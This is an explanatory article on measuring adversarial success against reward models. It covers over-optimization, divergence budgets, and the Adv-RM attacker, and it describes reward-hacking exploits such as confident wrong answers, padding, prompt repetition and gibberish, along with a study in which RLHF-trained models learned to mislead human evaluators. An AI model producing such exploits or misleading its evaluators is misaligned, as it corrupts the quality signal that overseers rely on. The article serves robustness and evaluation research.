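# Defining and normalizing adversarial success rates against reward models

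## What an attack on a reward model is and what its success rate must specify

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers train language models to raise these scores because paying people to rate every response produced in training would cost too much. An attack on a reward model is an attempt to find a poor response that gets a high score. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of prompts, on which the attacker finds one. Researchers use these rates to rank reward models by robustness and to check whether a repair worked. Both uses require rates that measure the same thing, but published rates often measure different things.

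### From preference pairs to a training target

Most reward models start from preference pairs. People read two responses to one prompt and choose the better. Developers then take an existing language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the chosen responses outscore the rejected ones. The standard recipe rests on a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry, in which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores. For a prompt $x$ and a score $r$, training lowers the average of

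$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For a reward model trained on preference pairs, equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that people prefer the first response, and a two-point lead corresponds to 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such pairs determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and a threshold that suits one reward model may make no sense for another.

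The language model being trained is called the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training loop in which the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The most common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers usually subtract a penalty for the policy's drift from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

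Both methods select for the score, which is true quality plus an error, so a response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Liu and colleagues stress that a small average error doesn't prevent this, since optimization concentrates on the responses where the error is large. Those responses tend to be unusual. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe strong optimization as pushing the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where surface features dominate the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training on those scores rewards a policy for apologizing whether or not anything went wrong.

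*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, in such training, the score typically keeps rising while true quality rises for a time and then often falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained policies directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. Ordinary policy training is therefore already a kind of attack. A deliberate attack runs a similar search with the goal of finding the reward model's errors.

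### Proxy score, gold quality and exploit

The proxy score is the number the reward model under attack assigns to a response. Gold quality is whatever that number should track. An exploit is a response with a high proxy score and low gold quality. Gold quality is harder to measure than the proxy score, so researchers use four stand-ins for it.

Human raters are the obvious judges of whether an answer is right, but they make mistakes, and training the policy can make those mistakes more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), evaluators' error rate on a question-answering task rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the policy trained against a task-specific reward model. On programming it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When a rater mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, the exploit isn't counted and the reported success rate is too low.

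A stronger language model is a cheaper judge, but it makes its own errors, and an exploit may fool both it and the target. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than any other part of the set-up. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model with a success rate of 83% when human annotators judged it, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as judge and 24% with Llama 405B.

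The third stand-in is a simulated gold reward model. Researchers pick a large reward model, treat its scores as the truth, label preference pairs with it, and train smaller reward models on those labels. Gold scores then take almost no effort to produce, but they measure agreement with another network, whose errors count as truth. The substitute seems to work in mathematics. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 14 reward models both with a gold model and with the correctness of the final answer, and the two references led to almost the same ranking of 16 benchmark designs. This is weak evidence that the substitute works for essays or advice, where no correct answer exists to compare with.

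Where one exists, an exact answer check can serve directly as gold quality. It compares the final answer with a known solution and returns right or wrong. Such checks reject correct answers in unfamiliar wording, which *TinyV* (2025) traces mainly to natural-language phrases in the response or the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found these false rejections especially when policies become stronger. Each false rejection makes a good response look like an exploit and raises the success rate. The check also makes the opposite error when it passes a right answer that rests on invented reasoning.

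In an invented example, the prompt is "A train covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours. What is its average speed?" and the right answer is 72 km/h. Proxy score and gold quality are both rated from 0 to 10. A proxy score of 7 or more is high, and a gold quality of 3 or less is poor.

| Response | Proxy score | Gold quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 72 km/h, with short working | 7.5 | 9 | Good, and the score is high |
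| 2. 450 km/h, with no working | 2.0 | 2 | Poor, and the score is low |
| 3. "72", with no unit or working | 5.0 | 7 | Underrated |
| 4. 72 km/h, after a page of headings and padding | 8.8 | 6 | Overrated |
| 5. 450 km/h, with polished steps and an assured tone | 9.2 | 1 | Exploit |

Only response 5 is an exploit. Response 4 gets a higher reward than it should, but it still gives the user the right speed. Response 2 gives the same wrong answer as response 5, but the reward model scores it correctly.

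Best-of-N sampling picks response 1 from the first three responses in the table, response 4 from the first four, and the exploit from all five. The selected response's proxy score rises from 7.5 to 8.8 to 9.2, while its gold quality falls from 9 to 6 to 1.

### Five questions for any success rate

Bukharin and colleagues report success rates above 80% against leading reward models. A bare sentence such as "the attack succeeds 80% of the time" has no definite meaning until its author answers five questions:

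1. Counting rule: which thresholds on proxy score and gold quality make a response an exploit?
2. Aggregation rule: how do several attempts on one prompt become one success or failure?
3. Attack budget: how much effort could the attacker spend, in queries, samples per prompt, training steps, computing time or some other unit?
4. Attacker class: what access to the reward model did the attacker have, and by what method did it search?
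5. Adaptation: did the attacker fit the attack to this reward model, or bring it ready-made?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for specifying what a success rate measures. It discusses jailbreaks, attacks that get a language model to comply with harmful requests, and treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which researchers must define before they can compare it. In the paper's analogy, a study that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would convince nobody, however large the sample. The paper's definition requires success criteria, a population of goals, the conditions of the attack, and an aggregation step. The population of goals corresponds here to the set of prompts, so comparing rates from different prompt sets requires the same caution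 as comparing survival over different periods.

Changing only the counting rule changes the success rate in the table of train answers. Under the thresholds above, one response in five is an exploit. If a success is instead any response that outscores response 1 but is worse than it, responses 4 and 5 both qualify and the rate is two in five. If a high proxy score is enough, the rate is three in five, and the best answer in the table counts as a successful attack. *RubricArmor* (2026), which concerns graders that check a response against a list of criteria, uses a strict rule under which the response must earn full reward and a separate quality judge must then confirm a defect that substantially lowers its quality. Under a lax rule, some responses will count as successes even with no attacker, and this background rate is called the noise floor.

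When an attacker gets more than one try per prompt, the success rate must specify how the tries are aggregated. In one run in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), the attacker produced eight outputs for each of 100 prompts, and 743 of the 800 outputs (92.875%) scored above a reference answer from GPT-5. At least one of the eight outputs beat the reference on 94 of the prompts (94%). The two rates are this close only because the failures were concentrated on a few prompts. All eight outputs failed on six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. An attack that worked one time in eight on every prompt, with independent tries, would score 12.5% by output and about 66% by prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that jailbreak rates usually give the share of goals met, not the share of attacks that work, so changing the aggregation can raise the rate with no change in the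 attack.

Attacks vary just as widely in the effort and access they require. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker is a language model that took about 12 hours to train on 16 A100 GPUs. An 80% success rate that requires that much computation indicates a very different weakness from the same rate achieved with a sentence typed by hand.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) sorts attacks on graders of step-by-step reasoning by how much access to the grader the attacker needs. Edits to the text need none. Optimized token strings need the grader's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score and can be computed only with the model's weights. A policy in training needs only the scores. With that access, policies reached rewards above 0.9 on competition mathematics while their accuracy stayed below 4%.

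The answer to the fifth question determines how to interpret a low success rate. A fixed exploit set is a list of attacks that someone wrote or found in advance and applies unchanged to every reward model. Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of three reward models: one gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. A fixed set containing only prompt repetition could expose the first model and make the other two look sound. An adaptive attack does not depend on a list including the right exploit, because the attacker searches for it or trains it against the particular model under test. Attacks found on one reward model sometimes work on another, which is called transfer, but a tester cannot assume they will. A low rate on a fixed set may mean that the reward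 model is robust, or only that the set contains exploits that work on other models.

### Why accuracy on preference pairs leaves the questions open

Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a hard version of this test with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. The responses come from 20 language models or from human writers, and nobody searched for ones that the reward model under test would score highly.

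A reward model can have high accuracy on a benchmark without being robust. In the train example, a benchmark made of responses 1 to 3 contains three pairs, and the reward model orders all of them correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Yet response 5 gets the highest score of the five responses and is the worst of them. If an untrained policy writes such a response once in a million tries, a benchmark with a few thousand responses will almost certainly contain none, but a policy may still find one during training.

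Experiments support this, and benchmark scores predict results less well when the search is stronger. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and results under best-of-16 sampling, across 113 reward models. In 17 PPO training runs, benchmark scores identified only the weak reward models, and some top scorers failed to improve a policy built from a different base model. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training.

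Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward model. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found a negative correlation, among the best reward models, between scores on the original RewardBench and results after training. Exploits do not explain all of these mismatches. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even an accurate reward model can make learning slow if its scores barely differ across the policy's responses.

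Better-designed accuracy tests recover part of the missing information. Kim and colleagues measured how far proxy and gold scores drift apart under best-of-1,024 sampling on mathematics problems. For one of their policies, accuracy on a test like RewardBench, which pairs a human solution with a GPT-4 error, explained about 3% of the variation between reward models in this drift. A test comparing three correct answers with three incorrect ones, drawn from a range of models, explained 94%. But best-of-N sampling, even at N = 1,024, selects only among responses the starting policy already writes, while a trained attacker can make rare responses common.

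Two direct comparisons of accuracy with robustness are harder to dispute. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, language models that check mathematical answers did better than rule-based checkers on a fixed test but were easier to exploit in training. Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model on the exploits their attacker had found, and after two rounds the attack stopped working. The retrained model's RewardBench score was nearly the same as the conventional model's (83.99 and 83.29, respectively).

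## Gao, Schulman and Hilton: measuring pressure by distance from the starting policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured an attacker's effort by how far the optimized policy had moved from its starting point, using KL divergence, rather than by counting queries, training steps or computing time. Their experiment, run at OpenAI, also established the simulated gold reward model as a substitute for human raters, and later studies copied both choices. KL divergence works fairly well for comparing reward models under one method of attack but badly for comparing methods, as Gao and colleagues warned. Later work has found further problems with it.

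### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT models, as their gold model. They used it to choose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, set a tenth aside for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. Since raw scores have no fixed zero, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

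Gold scores rose and then fell under both methods. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted them:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast gold quality improves at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it, with separate values for each method. Under the best-of-n curve, gold quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting policy's level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The value of $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger ones withstood more optimization. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score at almost the same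 KL divergence as the smaller one, which is desirable in a unit of pressure, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

One of their sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Best-of-100 picked a sentence about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and best-of-30,000 picked a sentence about potholes (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). The experiment treats the gold score as the true measure of quality, so the pothole sentence counts as a better answer than "A sponge".

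Gao and colleagues said the main limitation of their work was this mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also noted that reward models tend to resemble one another, which may make the simulation unlike real training. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and they expected their curves might not hold for policies that could.

### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

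For a prompt $x$, the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from its starting point $\pi_0$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

To estimate the divergence, one draws responses from the new policy, computes how many times more likely each is than under the starting policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. If a policy writes only responses from the top 1% of its old output, in their old proportions, each becomes 100 times more likely and the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this quantity, though often called a distance, isn't one in the mathematical sense. The divergence of A from B generally differs from that of B from A.

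Best-of-n sampling has a formula, which Gao and colleagues took from earlier work on summarization. Rank everything the starting policy might write by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of its output that scores below a given response. For one random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below rank $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of the winner's rank is $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the factor by which best-of-n makes a response at rank $u$ more likely. Averaging its logarithm gives

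$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the second integral equals $-1/n$.

| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence by the formula, in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds about 4 nats. The derivation also shows that best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was under the starting policy. An exploit that the starting policy writes once in a million tries therefore appears at most once in a thousand under best-of-1,000.

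Gao and colleagues, like several other groups, treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, making it nearly twice as likely as under the original model. The true divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

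The derivation fails when samples repeat. The error depends on n multiplied by the probability of the winning response under the starting policy. The formula is nearly exact when this product is far below 1, as it usually is for long free-form answers, but the error can be arbitrarily large when the product is far above 1. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the formula already loose at about 20 samples. Their proposed estimator, which uses the winning response's probability, closely followed the true value in their tests. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to more realistic reward models and showed that equality holds when every response has a different score and the scores vary continuously. Later theoretical papers, such as *Best-of-N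 through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), treat the formula as a bound.

For attacks on reward models, the correction matters most when responses are short, such as a single number or a yes-or-no verdict, and it changes little for essays.

### Equal KL, unequal pressure

In the 2022 experiment, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar proxy score. Gold quality also improved and later declined at larger KL distances under PPO. The formula for best-of-n's KL distance can only overstate it, so the true gap between the methods is at least as wide as the published one.

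Part of the explanation is that a policy can change in ways that don't affect its score. Suppose a starting policy phrases an answer in 1,000 equally likely and equally good ways, and training makes it always use one of them. The policy has moved ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is further than best-of-1,000 moves, but its score hasn't changed. Best-of-n causes almost no divergence of this kind, because it selects responses only by their score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant that draws a random number of samples and finds that its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average reward. PPO starts each step from the policy the last step produced, and without a penalty the divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

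A success rate measured after 6 nats of PPO can thus reflect a much weaker search than one measured after 6 nats of best-of-n. Even two PPO runs at the same divergence may not be comparable. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. They compared the penalty's effect on gold score to that of stopping training early, and cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

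They suggested the proxy score itself as another measure of pressure. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it, although PPO began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher gold peak. The proxy score helps with comparing attacks on one reward model, but not with comparing different reward models, because their raw scores have no common scale.

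### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL budget limits an attacker only if a small divergence rules out a large gain in score. Mroueh proved this holds when scores under the starting policy have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The average gain is then at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $\sigma$ equals the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, this bound is 1.9 standard deviations. Best-of-16 on normally distributed scores already gains about 1.8, so a cleverer method could do only slightly better at the same divergence.

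The ceiling disappears when the tail is heavy, meaning that the chance of a score above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that in this case, for any average score and any divergence above zero, some policy reaches that score at that divergence.

Suppose the starting policy's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one response in a billion scores above 1,000. A new policy writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Those responses score 1,500 on average, so the policy's average score rises by about 15 points, and its KL divergence is 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-2. If a policy instead produces scores above a million, it needs them only once in 100,000 responses to gain the same 15 points, and its divergence is 0.0003 nats. The divergence falls because the required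 frequency drops quickly as the scores get higher, while the logarithm of their rarity grows slowly. If the high scores are all errors, true quality does not change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The heavy-tail objection is weaker against a study that reports a success rate than against one that reports the average proxy score at a fixed KL divergence. In the invented case, the attacker succeeds on 1% or 0.001% of tries, and a success rate would show that. Making exploits common still requires a large divergence, whatever their scores. For example, raising a kind of exploit from one response in a million to one in two takes at least 6.2 nats.

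So far, the evidence mostly suggests that real reward models don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. Results for random strings of tokens were less clear but still consistent with light tails. They also proved a reassuring counterpart to their main theorem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They concede that independence probably fails in practice, and the rise and fall of gold scores in the 2022 experiment suggests they're right.

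Their search for high-scoring token strings shows another weakness of measuring pressure in nats, which is that an attack can have a very large divergence but take little computing time to find. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but Llama would write it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.02 points. A policy that always used it would have a divergence of about 1,340 nats, yet the search took eight hours on one H100 graphics processor.

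### Chi-squared and other distances

Several groups have proposed replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-1\right],$$

which averages the ratio of probabilities itself where KL averages its logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times more likely contributes 999 to the chi-squared average and 6.9 to the KL average. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from scores above 1,000 to scores above a million cut the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats. The chi-squared divergence rises from 100,000 to 100 million. As long as the starting policy's scores have a finite variance, the average gain cannot exceed their standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so the trick no longer comes free.

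Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argued that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization and built a preference-training method on chi-squared instead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a guarantee from it. If proxy and gold scores have correlation $\rho$ under the starting policy, and $\Delta$ is the change in an average score and $\sigma$ the starting standard deviation, then

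$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{gold}}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For best-of-n, Mroueh's bound on the chi-squared divergence is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is 7.3 at n = 16, 31 at n = 64 and 499 at n = 1,000. For a good proxy, with a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, the inequality guarantees a gold improvement of at least 0.66 standard deviations at n = 16, but guarantees no improvement by n = 64. The bound is conservative because it has to hold for the worst arrangement of errors, but that is the right case to consider when an attacker is looking for errors.

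The advantage of chi-squared over KL is much smaller in experiments than in theory. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the gold model, following the 2022 design. With the best setting for each penalty, the median gold score was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, against 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL result varied by 0.27 across five training runs, so the difference between the two penalties could easily be chance, but the benefit of having some penalty is too large to be explained that way.

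Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) strengthened the theoretical case in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, which studied methods that sample responses and score them with an imperfect reward model. They proved that, in the worst case, any such method falls short of a better policy by at least a quarter of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses and $C$ is one plus the better policy's chi-squared divergence. They also proved that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a threshold. Their own sampler, which limits chi-squared divergence, avoided the drop in accuracy that best-of-n showed on grade-school mathematics problems.

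Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a wider family, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL divergence, and order 2 is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on proxy scores raised to powers as high as the tenth, which preserves every ranking but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, gold scores no longer rose steadily with proxy scores. Penalties of higher order restored much of that relationship. Zhang and colleagues had to create these heavy tails artificially because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding two years earlier.

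All of these divergences depend only on the two policies, not on where the reward model is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) restricted a policy to the region covered by the reward model's training data. Gold scores held up at larger KL divergences than those at which an ordinary KL penalty had failed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model to give cautious scores to unfamiliar responses, and policies then did better without a KL penalty than with one. These results are evidence against treating a large KL divergence as a sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model. The divergence can still serve as a fixed budget for comparing reward models, because optimizing against a sturdier one should lose less gold quality at the same distance, provided the starting policy and optimization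 method are also held fixed.

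## Adv-RM: a loose and a strict rule for counting the same attacks

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved. Bukharin and colleagues instead trained a policy to look for exploits, a method they named Adv-RM, and counted its successes under two rules, one much stricter than the other. In the main simulated test, Adv-RM succeeded every time under both rules. Two better-known attacks had modest success rates under the looser rule and almost never succeeded under the stricter one.

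### Rewarding an attacker for disagreement

A policy trained only to raise a reward model's score often does so by writing good responses. An attacker looking for exploits needs some sign of low quality during training, and people can't rate every sample. Adv-RM gets that sign from a second reward model. If the target model scores a response high and the second model scores it low, at least one of them is wrong. The method works as long as the target is usually the one that is wrong.

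Write $R_1$ for the target's score and $R_2$ for the second model's. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the attacker receives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_1R_1(x,y)-\lambda_2R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the minimum target score for that prompt, and any response that scores below it gets a fixed penalty $C$. Bukharin and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1 and $C$ to −25, and tried 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda_2$. Their attacker started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model from Meta. The attack requires only the two scores, not the target's weights.

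Removing the threshold and the heavy weight on the second model shows what each is for. The example below uses invented scores, with $\lambda_2=10$ and a threshold of 1.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Adv-RM reward | With equal weights | With no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2 | −1 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Good response | 2 | 2 | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| Good response that the target overrates | 6 | 3 | −24 | 3 | −24 |
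| Nonsense that fools neither model | −3 | −3 | −25 | −25 | 27 |

With equal weights, the exploit gets no more reward than a good response that the target overrates. With no threshold, the attacker gets the most reward by writing nonsense that both models score low, because a one-point drop in the second model's score offsets a ten-point drop in the target's.

The experiments match this arithmetic. In a simulated setting, the full attack succeeded 92.91% of the time. With equal weights the rate fell to 16.41%, and without the threshold it fell to zero. Removing the step that filters the attacker's output lowered the rate only to 73.27%.

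### One wrongly ordered pair, or a truly poor response

The main simulated test used 128 prompts and followed the 2022 design, with a reward model's scores as gold quality. Under the standard rule, an attack succeeds if it yields one pair of responses that the target orders wrongly. With $G$ for gold quality and $y$ for an ordinary response, the attacker's response $y_a$ must satisfy

$$R_1(x,y_a)>R_1(x,y)\quad\text{and}\quad G(x,y_a)<G(x,y).$$

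The strict rule compares $y_a$ with the whole range of ordinary responses to the prompt. Its proxy score must exceed their average, and its gold score must lie far below theirs:

$$R_1(x,y_a)>\bar R_1(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{G(x,y_a)-\bar G(x)}{s_G(x)}<-1.96,$$

where the bars mark averages over ordinary responses and $s_G$ is the standard deviation of their gold scores. The fraction is called a z-score.

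In the earlier table of train answers, response 4 (the right speed after a page of padding) meets the standard rule. Suppose ordinary answers to that prompt have an average gold quality of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. The strict rule then counts only responses with a gold quality below 3.08, so it excludes response 4, which scores 6, and includes the polished wrong answer, which scores 1.

Strictness in this sense depends on how much ordinary responses vary. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the cut-off would rise to about 6.4 and response 4 would count. A z-score identifies responses that are unusually poor for the prompt, so when ordinary responses are consistently good, such a response may still be decent.

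Bukharin and colleagues describe a z-score below −1.96 as the bottom 5%. In a normal distribution, only 2.5% of values fall below −1.96, and the 5% figure also counts those above +1.96. The bottom 5% lies below about −1.64. The error makes their rule stricter than they describe, so it doesn't inflate the results.

TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, had a success rate of 18.8% under the standard rule and 0% under the strict one. Ordinary over-optimization scored 7.59% and 1.34%. To test over-optimization, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target for 150 steps, three times as long as it took to reach its best performance. Adv-RM scored 100% under both rules.

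TextFooler's synonym swaps barely change what a response means. If they make a good response slightly clumsier and the target prefers the clumsier copy, the standard rule counts a success. The over-optimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Most of the successes the standard rule counted for these two attacks were therefore small ranking errors, some of which would occur without an attacker. TextFooler has a much higher success rate than the over-optimized policy under the standard rule, but both rates are close to zero under the strict rule.

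Adv-RM's attacker wrote four responses per prompt, and Bukharin and colleagues kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. For TextFooler, they generated 50 candidates per prompt, or 100 according to their appendix, and kept those that raised the target's score most. Adv-RM had fewer tries but a better way of choosing among them, because disagreement with a second reward model hints at low quality, which both counting rules check for, and a large gain in the target's score doesn't. Selection can't explain the whole gap in success rates, since Adv-RM still succeeded 73% of the time without its filter.

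A smaller issue is that neither over-optimization figure (7.59% or 1.34%) corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 128, so Bukharin and colleagues probably scored that attack over a different number of responses.

### Three targets and three judges

A simulated gold model can't show whether people would find the responses poor, so Bukharin and colleagues attacked three public reward models. These were Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, built on Google's Gemma, and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron 70B and Nemotron 340B. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced them, and could rate two responses as similar in quality. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged pairs from 128 prompts. Each model was given every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

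These judges choose between two responses and give no gold score, so the rates below follow the standard rule.

| Target | Attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | TextFooler | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| | Over-optimization | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | TextFooler | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| | Over-optimization | 24% | 7% | 3% |
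| | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | TextFooler | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| | Over-optimization | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM succeeds far more often than the other attacks according to both Llama 405B and the human judges, but the ranking of the reward models is much less certain. Llama 405B's judgments make Llama-Nemotron 70B by far the most robust of the three, with an attack success rate of 24% against 82% for Nemotron 340B. Under human judgment, its rate is slightly higher than Nemotron 340B's (83% against 79%), a difference well within the sampling error of 50 pairs. Someone who chose a reward model based on Llama 405B's judgments would therefore be selecting for robustness that the human judgments don't show.

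Bukharin and colleagues suspect that their attacks also fool the language-model judges, which could explain the 24%. Llama-Nemotron 70B is also built on a Llama model, so target and judge may share some weaknesses, though the experiment doesn't test this. The double comparison may also lower the rate, because an attack counts as a failure if the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. The other 76% of cases may therefore include some where Llama 405B had no consistent preference, as well as those where it preferred the attacker's response.

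On TextFooler, DeepSeek-R1 errs in the opposite direction, finding two to three times as many successes as the human judges did on all three targets. Perhaps it penalized awkward synonyms where people considered the quality similar. A language-model judge can therefore overstate a success rate as well as understate it, and the direction can depend on the kind of attack.

Each of the three flaws described earlier was specific to one target: prompt repetition to the Skywork model, gibberish to Llama-Nemotron 70B and missing punctuation to Nemotron 340B. As these differences would suggest, Bukharin and colleagues found only weak transfer of attacks when the Skywork model was involved and none between the two Nemotron models, although Nvidia trained both.

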